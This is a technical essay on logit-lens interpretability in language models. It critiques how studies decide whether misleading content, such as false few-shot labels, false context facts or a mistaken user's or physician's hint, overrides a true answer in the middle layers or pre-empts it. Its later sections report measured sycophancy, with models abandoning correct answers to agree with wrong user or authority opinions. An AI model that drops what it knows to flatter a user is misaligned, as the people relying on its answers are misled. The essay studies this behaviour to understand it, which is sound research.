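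The second premise, that the true answer led on this particular prompt, requires a trajectory for the prompt and a way to tell a real lead from bias or noise. Liu's experiment shows how bias can get in. Every item scored in the lens test was a dog, so a lens that favoured the word "dog" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the description would also have scored nearly 100%. Liu argues that a control prompt with balanced labels removes any such bias, because both conditions use the same lens and the same target word. This keeps the bias out of the difference between the conditions, but both conditions scored near 100%, as they would under a bias towards "dog" even if the middle layers had not worked out the answer. Reading descriptions of cats through the same lens would help to settle whether they had.

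A search through many layers will usually find one where the true answer leads by chance. If the margins at ten early layers were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one would be positive in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Real margins aren't independent, because each layer adds to the same running total, but this also lets a chance lead last for several layers. That persistence weakens rules like the one in *Not Just RLHF*, which places the onset of an effect at the first of at least three consecutive layers where the logit lens gap exceeds 0.03. A better threshold would come from prompts on which the model has no information about the answer.

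Some accuracy scores don't measure whether the true label is ahead. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied false few-shot labels using "calibrated" accuracy. With two labels, they count a prediction as correct if the true label's probability is above its median over the dataset. Suppose the median probability of "positive" at some layer is 0.3, and on a favourable review it is 0.4. Calibrated accuracy counts this as correct, although "negative" is more probable at 0.6. This is a sensible way to remove a constant preference for one label, and a high score means that the hidden state distinguishes good reviews from bad ones.

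### Displaced, or never finished?

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because an early lead can disappear for reasons unrelated to the misleading content. Middle layers may favour Paris as the capital of France only because Paris is the most prominent French city. The early lead would then be an unfinished guess that happened to be right, produced in the same way as the wrong guess that Chicago is the capital of Illinois.

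One check is to remove anything misleading from the prompt and see whether the true answer keeps its lead. In Liu's experiment, it often didn't. With balanced labels, logit-lens accuracy still fell from about 100% to 49%, which is roughly chance. About half of the collapse therefore happened without the misleading labels.

Switching off the later layers gives weaker evidence that they displaced the truth than it may seem. Setting the contributions of all layers after 16 to zero and decoding the result is the same as reading the logit lens at layer 16, so recovering the true answer this way only repeats the original measurement. Deng scaled down the last 15% of layers to test whether they rescue correct answers, and at the extreme setting of zero this is also the logit lens at 85% of the depth.

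Halawi and colleagues zeroed the late attention heads and the late MLPs separately. In GPT-J, nearly all the improvement in accuracy on prompts with false labels came from removing the heads. Only attention can carry the false labels to the final position, so this result supports the premise that later layers override the true answer in a way that removing whole layers does not. A good result would also leave answers to neutral prompts unchanged, and would restore the true answer mainly on prompts where earlier layers had favoured it.

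Copying activations from a matched control run can show that the misleading content caused the difference in the output, but it also matters which layers are copied. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu recovered 89% of the gap in the probability of "dog" by copying attention outputs at layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15. The first three come before layer 11, where "dog" still led on nearly every item, so the labels had evidently influenced the network before the supposed override began.

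### An eight-layer example

The following invented margins are for one question in an eight-layer model. Pressured A and pressured B are two versions of the misleading prompt.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Pressured A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Pressured B | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

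The model gives the same wrong answer with the same final margin in cases A and B. In A, the true answer is overtaken. Its lead peaks at 1.1 at layer 5, it last leads at layer 6, and the margin falls by 2.6 from its peak to the end. In B, the true answer is pre-empted, meaning it never leads. The margin still falls by 1.5, from 0 to −1.5, so a falling margin alone is not evidence that the true answer lost a lead.

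Researchers have proposed several measures for summarising trajectories like these, and most of them can't separate A from B without help.

| Measure | Neutral | Pressured A | Pressured B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lead of the true answer | 3.0 | 1.1 | none |
| Last layer at which it led | 8 | 6 | none |
| Drop from highest margin to last | 0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Critical layer, compared with neutral | – | 7 | 6 |
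| Change of mind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Prediction depth | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The *critical layer* is where results under misleading prompts begin to diverge from results under correct or neutral prompts. Halawi and colleagues defined it precisely as the layer at which the accuracy gap first reaches half of its final value. With margins instead of accuracy, the final gap is 4.5 for both A and B, and it first exceeds 2.25 at layer 7 for A and layer 6 for B. The critical layer shows when the misleading content took effect relative to another prompt, but not which answer was ahead before that.

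The critical layers reported in different papers aren't always comparable either. Wang and colleagues use the term for the layer where the logit lens distributions for the two prompts differ most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this is layer 32, the last layer, although the model's preferences had already diverged at around layers 16 to 19. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines a "peak layer" as the first layer from which the suggested answer's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct answer's, and finds it at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both A and B would have a peak layer, since the rival eventually takes a lasting lead in each.

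Hu and colleagues designed their "change of mind" measure for late correction. Writing $m_\ell$ for the margin at layer $\ell$ and $m_L$ for the last one, it is

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \min(0, m_L) - \min_\ell m_\ell$$

if the wrong answer leads at any layer, and 0 otherwise. It measures how much of the wrong answer's largest lead has gone by the end. Under A and B the wrong answer's largest lead is at the last layer, so both score 0. Reversing the signs gives a measure of the true answer's lost lead,

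$$\max_\ell m_\ell - \max(0, m_L)$$

whenever the truth leads somewhere. This is 1.1 for A and 0 for both B and the neutral prompt.

Their "time to decision" is the first layer from which the true answer stays level or ahead until the end. (The printed formula takes the largest such layer, which would always be the last, but the description makes clear that it should take the first.) If the model ends with the wrong answer, the measure is set to the number of layers, so it is 8 for A, B and any other trajectory that ends in a wrong answer.

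*Prediction depth* is defined by the model's final answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced it for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They classified each image at every layer by its 30 nearest neighbours in the training data, and recorded the layer from which these classifications all agreed with the network's final one. Belrose and colleagues adapted it to language models, defining it as the number of layers after which the lens's top prediction stops changing. Here it distinguishes A from B, because it is 7 for A and 3 for B. But a model that switched between two wrong answers until layer 7 would have the same prediction depth as A.

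Deng's two measures also use the final output as their reference, but apply it to a pair of prompts. The prompts differ in a word or phrase that swaps which answer is correct, and Deng subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's at each layer to cancel any constant lens bias. The "maximum wrong dip" is the furthest this difference goes against its final sign between 25% and 90% of the depth, and the "commit layer" is the last depth at which the sign disagrees with the output. In Deng's experiments the output was nearly always right, so a dip indicated a temporary wrong answer. On pairs where misleading content had made the output wrong, a dip would instead indicate a true answer that was later overridden. The measure can't show whether one prompt or both produced the dip.

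The *Decision Score* of Wang and colleagues rescales the logits of the four options at each layer. For option $x$ with logit $l_x$,

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where $l_{\max}$ and $l_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest of the four logits and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top option always scores almost exactly 1 and the bottom one 0, unless all four are tied. Suppose the logits at layer 2 are 0.02 for D, 0.01 for A and C, and 0 for B. D then scores 1 and B scores 0, just as they would at layer 30 with logits of 9, 5, 5 and 1. Tiny early differences can look like firm preferences. Within one prompt the score does preserve which answer is ahead, but the size of the lead is lost.

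### When an average reverses and no prompt does

Most published trajectories are averages over many prompts, and an average can cross zero even if no individual trajectory does. Suppose that on half of the prompts the true answer leads throughout, with a margin of 3 at layer 5 and 0.5 at the last layer. On the other half it never leads, and the margins at those layers are −1 and −3. The average margin then falls from 1 to −1.25, which looks as if the model favoured the true answer and then overrode it, even though this didn't happen on any prompt.

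Averaging only over prompts that end in the wrong answer removes this illusion. If their average margin is positive at layer 5, the true answer must have led there on at least one prompt and later lost that lead. It may have led on only one, since a margin of 20 on one prompt and −1 on nine others gives an average of 1.1.

Averaging over prompts can also hide reversals. If a quarter of the prompts are like A and the rest are like B, the average margin never rises above 0.025, even though the true answer was overtaken on every prompt like A.

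Raw accuracy is safer because it counts the prompts on which the true answer leads, regardless of the size of the lead. If the true answer leads its rival on 70% of prompts at layer 16 and on 40% at the end, it must have been overtaken on at least 30% of prompts. The real share could be higher, because the true answer may have taken the lead on other prompts after layer 16. Averaging therefore can't explain the fall from nearly 100% to 0% in Liu's results, whatever the lens's bias towards "dog". Calibrated accuracy gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't record which answer was ahead.

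Pandey's measure, *peak excess*, compares pressured prompts where the model agreed with the mistaken user to those where it correctly disagreed. The gap at each layer is the disagreeing group's average margin minus the agreeing group's. Peak excess is the amount by which the largest gap exceeds the final one, as a percentage of the final gap. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at 20.12 and ended at 8.87, an excess of 127%. Pandey interprets a middle-layer peak as a sign that the model had settled on the correct answer before a late override.

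The gap between the two groups' average margins can peak before the final layer even if the true answer was never favoured and then overridden. If the average margin goes from 5 to 2 on prompts where the model disagreed and from −5 to −2 on prompts where it agreed, the gap shrinks from 10 to 4, and peak excess is 150%. Yet the true answer may never have led on any prompt where the model agreed. Peak excess can also be zero when the true answer led and was then overtaken on every one of those prompts. If the true answer leads by 1 in the middle layers for both groups, and its margin then rises to 3 where the model disagreed and falls to −3 where it agreed, the gap grows from 0 to 6. Pandey's figure of 0% for Llama-3.1-70B is therefore weak evidence that larger models have no late override.

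## False examples in the prompt and the layers that copy them

The idea that a language model can compute a true answer and then override it comes largely from 2023 experiments by Halawi and colleagues on false few-shot labels. Earlier studies had measured how false labels changed a model's answers. Halawi and colleagues read out the model's prediction after every layer and found that accuracy was often higher partway through the network than at the end.

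The researchers used 14 text-classification datasets, including film reviews, financial news, hate speech and pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing. They added a toy dataset called Unnatural, in which the model sorts words such as "onions" and "hockey" into vegetables, sports and animals. The 11 models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters, and three had extra training to follow instructions.

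Within each prompt, the false labels were a cyclic permutation of the true ones, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "vegetable". With two classes, this swaps the labels. Each prompt contained up to 40 such examples, and the researchers ran 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset.

GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 examples with permuted labels than after 40 with correct ones. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 with a half-and-half mixture of correct and permuted labels. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J also chose the specific wrong label that the permuted examples indicated about twice as often after 40 examples as with none.

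### The critical layer and "overthinking"

GPT-J's calibrated accuracy, measured with the logit lens, was much the same in the earlier layers whether the examples in the prompt were correct or false. The two accuracy curves diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, which makes this the model's critical layer. After it, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this fall overthinking, a term from earlier work on stopping a network before its last layer.

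When the examples in the prompt had false labels, GPT-J's prediction at layer 16 was more accurate than its final prediction on all but one task. In Llama 2 7B, layer 19 was more accurate than the last layer on every task. In the Pythia models, the earlier layer was more accurate on only 11 or 12 of the 16 tasks. The layer used for the comparison also varied oddly, from layer 13 in the model with 2.8 billion parameters to layer 5 in the one with 6.9 billion and layer 16 in the one with 12 billion. If the researchers chose these layers after seeing each layer's accuracy, some of the advantage is due to chance.

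The average accuracies, in per cent, show how much the late layers matter. Each has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, full model | 42.0 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| False labels, late layers removed | 44.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| False labels, only late attention heads removed | 46.1 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| False labels, only late MLPs removed | 42.9 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
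| Correct labels, full model | 54.2 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Correct labels, late layers removed | 53.7 | 64.0 | 62.2 |

Random guessing would score roughly 37% on these datasets, so the full GPT-J does no better than chance under false labels. Removing the layers after 16 raises its score by about ten points, but the shortened model still scores 16 points lower with false labels than with correct ones, where it reaches 64.0%. The gap in the full model is 28 points, so more than half of it already exists by layer 16. In GPT2-XL about three quarters of the gap exists by the layer where the model is cut, and in GPT-NeoX nearly all of it does. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from false labels keeping the model from favouring the true answer in the first place, rather than from later layers overriding it.

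GPT-NeoX gains less than one point, well within the margin of error. The cut in the table comes after layer 32, but cutting after layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks, so an earlier cut might have gained more. Halawi and colleagues mention that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even with correct examples, so some of the late decline may be unrelated to false labels.

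Beating the last layer is weak evidence that a middle layer favours the true answer. One variant of the film-review experiment replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". These letters get their meaning only from the examples, so a middle layer has no true label to favour. The middle layers still beat the last one, but they scored no better than chance while the last layer scored worse. With the real words, middle-layer accuracy rose above chance. That is better evidence that those layers favour the truth, and it suggests that the model doesn't treat "Positive" and "Negative" as arbitrary symbols.

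The prompt's format also matters. With ten of the 15 formats tested for the film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy under false labels rose and then fell across the layers. Four formats did not show this pattern, and with the last one GPT-J did badly whether the labels were true or false.

These curves do not follow any single review from layer to layer. They also show calibrated accuracy, and only a fall in raw accuracy guarantees that some true labels stopped being the most probable. GPT-J's raw accuracy was noisier and at early layers sometimes no better than the baseline, but on a majority of tasks it was higher at an intermediate layer than at the final one. As measured by the logit lens, some true labels were therefore the most probable at an intermediate layer but not at the end.

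Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens works badly. On SICK, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, calibrated accuracy under false labels peaked at about 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the end. Chance is 33% because SICK has three labels, so the peak is small, but it is more convincing because the tuned lens is trained to imitate the final output.

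### How a false induction head copies a label

Only attention can bring the false labels to the position where the model answers, so Halawi and colleagues looked for the attention heads that do this. They started with induction heads, a known type. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to the word that followed the first one and raises the score of "Lovelace".

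A false induction head copies the false label that followed earlier words of the same class. If the prompt contains "tomato: sport", "hockey: animal" and "kale: sport", and ends with "beet:", the head copies "sport" because that label followed the other vegetables.

1. Early layers compute that tomato, kale and beet are all vegetables.
2. Other attention heads carry this information from each word to the label after it, so the hidden state at the first "sport" reflects that a vegetable came before.
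3. At the final position, the false induction head matches beet with the earlier vegetables and attends mostly to the labels that followed them.
4. The head adds a vector to the final hidden state that raises the logit of "sport".

The experiments measured the last two steps. The first two are the usual explanation of how such a match is possible. They would also explain why these heads are mainly in later layers, since the model has to identify the classes first.

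To find the heads, the researchers gave each one a prefix-matching score. If $a_i$ is the attention that the head pays from the final position to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of classes, the score is

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i$$

With three classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on labels after vegetables and a total of 0.2 on all other labels scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A head that divides its attention equally among the three classes scores 0, however much attention it gives to labels. In the three models that the researchers plotted, scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

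They then took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. The gap between correct and false prompts shrank by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, while accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. They had chosen the heads using only the toy dataset, so they hadn't fitted the choice to the test datasets. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy under false labels.

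The results were less consistent for the other kinds of bad example. Removing the five heads cut the gap by 31.5% for random labels and 15.1% for half-correct labels, but removing the five random heads widened those gaps by 18.7% and 16.5%, which is more than arbitrary heads should matter. These figures are averages of percentages, so a dataset with a very small gap can change them a lot.

The researchers also applied the logit lens to the output of each of the five heads separately. On the toy dataset, the heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads clearly push towards the false label, but the 6.5 overstates how strongly, because the lens rescales a head's small output as if it were the whole hidden state.

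Random heads are also a lenient comparison, since they come from every layer and mostly don't attend to labels. A stricter comparison would remove late heads that attend to labels regardless of class, since Halawi and colleagues show that such heads exist. The removal experiment is good evidence that the copying heads carry the influence of false labels, but it doesn't show whether the true answer was ahead when they acted. A head that copies "sport" lowers the margin whether the margin was positive or negative beforehand.

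### When the prompt asks for the false label

A person who read 40 film reviews with every favourable one marked "negative" would probably conclude that someone had swapped the labels. Answering "negative" for the next favourable review would then be sensible, and wouldn't mean the person no longer knew it was favourable. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scores the same behaviour in models as correct, and all the models tested learned it on tasks where the answer depends on understanding the supplied text.

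This suggests that the true label could also rise and fall because the model is following the swapped labels. It could first identify a review as favourable and then translate "positive" into "negative". A lens would show the true label ahead in the middle layers and behind at the end, just as if the model had suppressed it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) connects false induction heads with heads that models use for off-by-one addition, where every sum in the examples is one too high. Removing such heads to make a model more truthful could therefore also make it worse at learning unusual tasks.

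The translation explanation can't cover every case. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping early also gave better accuracy than running the whole model when the labels were random, and random labels follow no rule that a model could apply.

Models also don't follow flipped labels very consistently. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with one to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% accuracy over eight datasets when the labels were correct and 52.8% when they were flipped. On one set of film reviews, it gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped one 52.6%, which is roughly what one would expect if the reviews and the examples influenced its answers about equally.

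A better test uses examples that, as a whole, support the right answer. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, had Qwen3 and Llama 3 models infer a rule from examples, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for, and corrupted one of the examples. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and it still fell when seven correct examples surrounded the false one. Qwen3-4B used the corrupted rule in 81% of the cases where the corruption turned its right answer into a wrong one.

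Here the logit lens shows no early lead for the truth. The correct and corrupted rules both had almost no probability until late in the network, then rose together, with the correct one ending ahead on average (0.39 against 0.22). These averages include prompts that the model answered correctly, so reversals could still have occurred on the rest. But Jiao and colleagues found late heads whose support for the correct rule dropped when one example was false, and earlier heads that attended too much to examples in particular positions. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%.

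### One label for everything

Liu's "dog" and "cat" experiments are the closest recent parallel to the original result. Six Pythia, Llama and Qwen base models scored 12% or less when all eight examples carried the same wrong label, against 51 to 86% with balanced labels. Placing one correct example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing it first made no difference. This looks more like copying from recent text than using all eight examples as evidence.

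Liu's tests of individual heads agree only partly with the work on GPT-J. In Pythia-1B, copying the outputs of four heads from a prompt with correct labels recovered 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog". But zeroing the two heads that contributed most to "cat" over "dog" reduced accuracy on balanced prompts and left the probability of "dog" near zero, apparently because other heads can also promote "cat".

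Liu also argues that false induction heads can't be the whole explanation. When the examples used a mixture of five nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models placed 42 to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog", although there was no single label to copy. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a head that attends to several labels at once will copy a mixture of them. Also, in a four-animal version of the task, the right animal had a probability of 0.2% or less even with no examples in the prompt, so the nonsense labels may not have suppressed the right answer.

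Evidence about individual questions is scarcer. On questions answered using a supplied text, *CoRect* (2026) counted 154 cases in which the reference answer appeared in the middle layers and was lost later, and 128 in which it was dominant until the last layer. So reversals happen on single questions, not only in averages, but the counts depend on the reference answers being true. In the paper's main example, the reference answer is that one season of a television programme had 111 episodes, which seems implausible.

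### A stated falsehood against a remembered fact

A false sentence that contradicts a fact the model learned in training creates a simpler conflict than false labels do. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question asking for Poland's capital. They paired every country with every false capital, which made 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B answered with the capital it had learned in training 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time. It gave the learned answer more often for countries that appeared frequently in its training data. Larger models also gave the learned answer more often overall, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested.

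When Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of a single attention head by −0.7, the false city appeared in 86% of answers and the remembered one in 4%. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising remembered answers from 43% to 50%. The head promoted geographical words in general, and the intervention failed on a broader set of facts. The head helped the model recall capitals, but there is no sign that it represented truth.

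*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used more repetitive prompts, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the false company in 96% of cases. On average, the false word was clearly ahead from about the fifth of the 12 layers. The true word's logit rose throughout, but the false word's lead kept growing, so the average pattern resembles pre-emption.

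Late attention heads can copy false labels, but they can also act against a false word in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues found two heads in the last two layers that attended to the false word and lowered its score. Multiplying these heads' attention to that word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found a serious fault in the data. The original study was supposed to include only facts that the model knew, but even without the false sentence, GPT-2 small's first choice was the true answer on just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After the team removed the other prompts, the model still favoured the false answer 95% of the time. Of the rewordings they tested, asking a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of repeating the sentence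 made the biggest difference, raising the share of true answers to 49.8%. Much of the original effect evidently came from GPT-2 completing a sentence that it had just read.

The two helpful heads had no strong equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B, where the best interventions Dotsinski and colleagues found raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of each word's logit appeared in the last layer, and the researchers suspect that the logit lens misses part of what this model does. Even in GPT-2, boosting the two heads worked best for cars and computers, where the product's name often contains the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

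*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) gives another reason not to expect fixed "truth heads" and "copying heads". Of the heads that most favoured the supplied text when a single word contradicted the model's memory, half had the opposite effect when a coherent passage contradicted it. Newer models also seem to resist a supplied text less than Yu and colleagues' results for larger models suggest. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting text at least 94% of the time, and did so only slightly less often for the facts they were most certain of than for those they were least certain of.

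## Agreement with a mistaken user

A mistaken user creates much the same conflict as a false sentence in the prompt, except that the falsehood comes from the person the model is answering. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues concluded that user opinions suppress learned knowledge in the later layers. Their measurements fit a different description better, because on average the right answer never got far enough ahead for later layers to override it.

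### An opinion before the question

Wang and colleagues began each prompt with the user's opinion ("I believe the right answer is B"), followed by the exam question, its four options and an instruction to reply with one letter. The seven models they tested agreed with the user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. They then applied the logit lens to the layers of two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

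In Llama's first ten layers, the right and wrong options had similar scores whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The scores under the two prompts diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The right answer rose under the neutral prompt and the user's answer rose under the pressured one, with a turning point near layer 19 in Llama and near layer 22 in Qwen. According to the paper, opinions "prevent the emergence of fact-based preferences", which describes pre-emption. The paper reports averages and doesn't count questions on which the true answer led and then lost, so there may still be some.

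The paper also describes a second stage, in which the model's representations diverge more deeply a few layers after its preference shifts. The evidence is that the KL divergence between the two prompts' logit-lens predictions stays negligible until the late layers. But the logit lens gives vague predictions in early layers whatever the prompt, and two vague predictions can't differ much. The late rise in divergence may mostly show that the lens has begun to give clear predictions.

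To test causation, Wang and colleagues copied Llama's layer-32 state between runs of a neutral prompt and a pressured prompt. Copying from neutral to pressured cut agreement by 36%, and copying the other way raised it to 47%. However, layer 32 is the last layer, so its state at the answer position already contains the finished choice, and copying it transfers the answer regardless of how the model reached it. The result would have been the same whether the true answer had led until layer 31 or had never led.

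### A hint after the question

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* reverses the order in its prompts, which give a medical licensing question and its options before a line such as "Hint: A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B."

The position of the user's opinion in the prompt matters because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An opinion placed before the question can affect how the model processes every word of it. If the opinion comes after the question and the options, the hidden states there are the same in every layer as they would be without it, so they keep any information the model has computed about the right option. The opinion can then affect only the hidden states from its own tokens onward, including those at the position where the model answers.

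This order might seem more likely to produce overtaken answers, and the paper's logit-lens results look like an override at first. The trajectories with a hint match those without one until layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. The hinted letter's score then rises sharply while the correct letter's score drops sharply.

But a match with the neutral prompt is evidence of a lead only if the true answer leads under the neutral prompt at that depth. Chen and colleagues measured this in the same Llama and Gemma models, using science questions. With no opinion in the prompt, the correct letter's share of the probability first passed 40% at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma. The medical hint appears to take over at these same layers. Before them, the trajectories probably match because neither run has an answer yet, which again suggests pre-emption.

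In the paper's causal test, the researchers computed a "hint vector" for each question by subtracting the neutral state at the takeover layer from the state with the physician's hint. Adding this vector to the neutral state flipped 63 to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. Since the sum is the hinted state, this is equivalent to activation patching. It shows that by the takeover layer, the state at the answer position is enough to produce most of the flips.

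An average hint vector flipped at most 7%. The researchers conclude that the signal depends closely on each question's content, so no general vector could remove it. A simpler explanation may be that the hints named different letters, so averaging vectors that push towards A, B, C and D would cancel most of the push. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would test this.

### Erased, or replaced by another letter?

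The medical paper makes the stronger claim that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's representations. The researchers trained probes on neutral prompts to identify the correct letter, froze them, and applied them to prompts with the physician's hint. On questions that Gemma-2-9B got wrong because of the hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the takeover layer, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A nonlinear probe did just as badly, and the researchers take this to rule out the answer having moved to a form a linear probe can't read.

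Erasure alone can't explain a score as low as 0.05. The probe had probably learned to predict the letter the model was about to give, as with the frozen probe in *Not Just RLHF*. Suppose 100 answers flip from D to B, and a probe correctly predicts the model's output 95% of the time. It will predict D at most five times, whether or not the state also contains a readable trace of D. A nonlinear probe trained on the same prompts has the same flaw.

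Figures in *Not Just RLHF* support this explanation. Besides the probe's accuracy, the paper reports how often pressure moved the model to the wrong answer. It counts the model as having moved if its layer-25 state is closer to the states that normally go with the wrong letter than to those that go with the right one. In nine of the 12 main conditions, this rate and the probe's accuracy add up to between 94% and 101%. The two figures are therefore largely opposite ways of reporting the same measurement, so the fall in the probe's accuracy adds little evidence about what happened to the model's representation of the true answer.

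There are also signs that the model retains its medical knowledge when it agrees with a mistaken physician. In one case, Gemma reasoned aloud about a diabetic patient and correctly worked out that the urine would have low pH and low bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's suggested option, which listed high bicarbonate. The researchers also document other kinds of failure.

A fairer test would train a new probe on pressured prompts to predict the correct letter. The baseline would then be one third, not one quarter, because the hinted letter is always wrong and a probe that detected only the hint could guess among the other three. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes on pressured prompts, but on the outputs of individual heads. The heads that normally retrieve the right answer strongly encoded the user's answer instead. This is evidence that the user's answer replaces the right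 one in those heads, but it doesn't show what the full state contains. A hint that comes last cannot erase the right answer from the whole network, because it leaves the states at the question unchanged.

### Does it matter who is mistaken?

The two studies' results also differ on expertise. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. Agreement varied by less than five percentage points in six of the seven models, and in the seventh, Pythia 6.9B, it rose by about seven points from beginner to expert. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, a wrong hint had almost no effect when it was attributed to a first-year medical student. When the same hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, accuracy on questions that the models otherwise answered correctly fell to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma.

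Part of the difference comes from who claims the expertise. Wang and colleagues also tested opinions attributed to a third person ("they believe"), and there their own data show an effect of expertise in all four instruction-tuned models:

| Agreement with a third person's wrong opinion | Beginner | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 35.3% |
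| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 60.6% |

The three models without instruction training showed no consistent rise. The paper's conclusion that models don't represent expertise therefore holds at most for users describing themselves. The paper bases this conclusion on a two-dimensional plot in which prompts from beginners and experts cluster together, far from prompts that give only an opinion. But every beginner and expert prompt has an extra sentence about the speaker, and a plot that shows only the largest differences could easily hide a smaller one between beginners and experts.

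The medical effect is still much larger, perhaps because its personas belong to a familiar hierarchy in the subject of the question. Other results vary by model. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer might be") with one attributed to "a Stanford professor". When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, it abandoned 38% of its correct answers after the user's suggestion and 84% after the professor's. For Llama-3.1-8B, both figures were about 51%.

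### Heads that carry the opinion

If a user's opinion pre-empts the true answer, the opinion should reach the answer position before any answer does. Chen and colleagues tested this with two changes to the prompt, each of which makes the model give a different letter. In the pressured prompt, the user names a wrong option. In the label-swapped prompt, the user gives no opinion, but two options swap letters, so helium becomes (B) and the correct reply changes from D to B.

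The researchers copied the neutral run's state at the final position into each of these runs, one layer at a time. If $m$ is the final log-odds of the original letter over the new one, the share of the change that each copy undoes is

$$R_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{patched at }\ell} - m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{neutral}} - m_{\text{changed}}}$$

An $R_\ell$ of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. With swapped labels, $R_\ell$ stayed near 0 up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, so the model had not retrieved any answer before then. With the user's opinion, $R_\ell$ began to rise at around layer 12. For several layers, the final position therefore contains the effect of the user's remark but no answer for it to override, and retrieval is already biased when it starts at layer 17.

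A few attention heads carry the user's opinion to the final position. Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four most influential early heads with those from the neutral run. On questions chosen because the opinion had flipped the model's answer, this reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carry the opinion.

The opinion heads don't work like the false induction heads that copy false labels. Eight of the top ten stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", without using its name or letter, and none of the ten met the usual criteria for an induction head. They seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. When the researchers copied a head's output into a run on an unrelated question, the opinion heads raised the probability of the original question's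 wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the later retrieval heads.

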